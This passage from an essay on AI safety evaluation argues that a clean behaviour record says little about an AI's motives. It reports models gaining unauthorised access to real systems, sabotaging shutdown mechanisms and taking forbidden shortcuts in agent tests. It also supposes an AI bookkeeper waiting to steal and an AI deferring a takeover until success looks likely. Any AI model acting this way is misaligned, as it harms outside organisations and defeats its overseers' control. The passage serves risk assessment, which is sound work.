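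Believing that a situation isn't real can also lead a model to do things it might otherwise avoid. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, so the systems they broke into were real.

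These incidents prove that the models could carry out the break-ins. They are weaker evidence that the models would have broken into systems they knew were real, because the models had been told to expect a simulation. The victims suffered the break-ins whatever the models believed, so a developer has to guard against mistaken beliefs as well as bad motives.

### Misunderstood instructions and miscounted acts

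Sometimes a model does something forbidden because it has misunderstood what people want. Researchers reported in 2025 that models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working on simple maths tasks, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that a later analysis found unclear instructions could explain much of this. A model that has to finish a set of problems, and then learns that its computer is about to shut down, must guess which takes priority. If it keeps the computer running because it thinks its user would want the answers, it has made an error of judgement that clearer instructions might correct. Clearer instructions might not change the behaviour of a model that does so because it wants to go on existing.

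In the office tasks, making the rules vague raised the rate of shortcuts from 1.9% to 6.7%, so some agents take shortcuts that nobody has clearly forbidden, either because they can get away with it or because they think it's allowed. Vague rules don't explain the 37 shortcuts that agents took when the official route was blocked and the rules forbade those shortcuts, though the agents may have failed to find or understand the rules. The researchers can show that an agent opened the right document, but not how the agent interpreted it.

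Automatic scoring can also count innocent acts as shortcuts. Three of the 86 recorded shortcuts probably weren't shortcuts. In two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had followed the official procedure and refused to tamper with the controls. The scoring program seems to have flagged Sonnet because a command that only read a file contained a word that looked like an instruction to write one. These errors hardly change the overall rate of 5.1%, but Sonnet's own rate was low enough for two false alarms to matter.

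### Options an agent has never had

A record of good behaviour is evidence about an agent's motives only if an agent with worse motives would probably have left a different record. Suppose a company uses an AI bookkeeper that can read its accounts but can't move money. After a million transactions, the bookkeeper has stolen nothing. It would have the same record whether or not it wanted to steal. If the company initially thought there was a 50% chance that the bookkeeper wanted to steal, it should still think so.

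Now suppose the company lets the bookkeeper make payments, which gives the bookkeeper 50 good chances to steal. The company would learn far more from these than from a million transactions with no chance to steal. A thief that took each chance with a probability of 10% would pass up all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. If the bookkeeper still steals nothing, the probability that it is this kind of thief falls from 50% to about 0.5%.

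However, the company still can't tell whether the bookkeeper is honest or is waiting to steal a very large sum, since either kind of bookkeeper would pass up the 50 chances to steal small ones. To find out, the company would have to offer a large sum or find other evidence of what the bookkeeper wants.

AI testers have the same problem with the acts that worry them most. They can give a model a chance to take a few hundred credits from another team, but they can't safely give it a real chance to take control of a country's power grid. They can simulate that chance, but the model may suspect a test. They therefore have to infer what it would do with a real one from how it responds to smaller or simulated temptations. That inference is reasonable if the same motives govern its choices in both cases. An aversion to taking what belongs to others might well apply to both credits and power grids,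 but a model that declines the credits only because they aren't worth the trouble might still take control of the grid.

An agent may also have had an option without noticing it. Most of Qwen's mailbox runs ended before the model had dealt with the conflict, so they provide little evidence of what it would have chosen.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but the reviewers attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or to training that had given the models good motives. They thought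 the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

(The review was fairly brief, and METR worked only from Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts, and METR didn't change its conclusions.)

So Anthropic and METR agreed about the present risk, but their reasons have different implications for the future. An AI may have avoided some harmful act for any of these reasons:

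| Why the AI hasn't done it | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|
| It lacks the skill | The reason disappears once it has the skill |
| It could try, but expects to fail | The reason weakens as its chances improve |
| It wouldn't want to do it even if it were sure to succeed | The reason lasts as long as its motives do |

An argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain skills holds only until models gain them, and a forecaster can sometimes estimate when that will be. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, and the best public models have reached up to 27 hours. Suppose a dangerous project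 would take a skilled person 200 hours. Three doublings, or about eleven months at the present rate, would bring the models to 216 hours. The real project might be harder in ways that these tasks don't measure, and the trend could change. But someone who called the model safe only because it couldn't do the project should expect to need another argument within a year or so.

An AI that holds back only because it expects to fail is harder to recognise. If it needs a 60% chance of success before it would attempt a takeover, and currently has a 1% chance, its record is the same as that of an AI that would never attempt one. A forecaster who attributes this record to good motives will predict that a more capable successor with the same motives will behave just as well. But the successor might have a 70% chance of success, and would then attempt a takeover even though its motives hadn't changed.

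Good motives would support a much longer forecast, but motives may change along with skills whenever developers train a new model or train an old one further. Anthropic's argument relies partly on experience with its earlier models, which is reasonable if the company trains the new ones in a similar way. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might suspect tests more often than the company believes.

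METR had relied on limited capabilities before, in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, where it agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low (METR, 2025). It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that the report's evaluations wouldn't make obvious, but considered this unlikely given experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities. Both low estimates may have been right when METR made them. But a second estimate that rests mainly on what models can't do adds little evidence about what they would choose to do.

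Testers can try to separate the reasons in the table by supplying what the model lacks. They can give it simulated tools in place of a missing skill, as in PropensityBench, and they can write a scenario in which success looks certain. If the model still declines, that is some evidence of good motives. The evidence is strongest when the model believes the scenario, but a model capable enough to have a real chance of taking over would probably also be good at recognizing invented scenarios.
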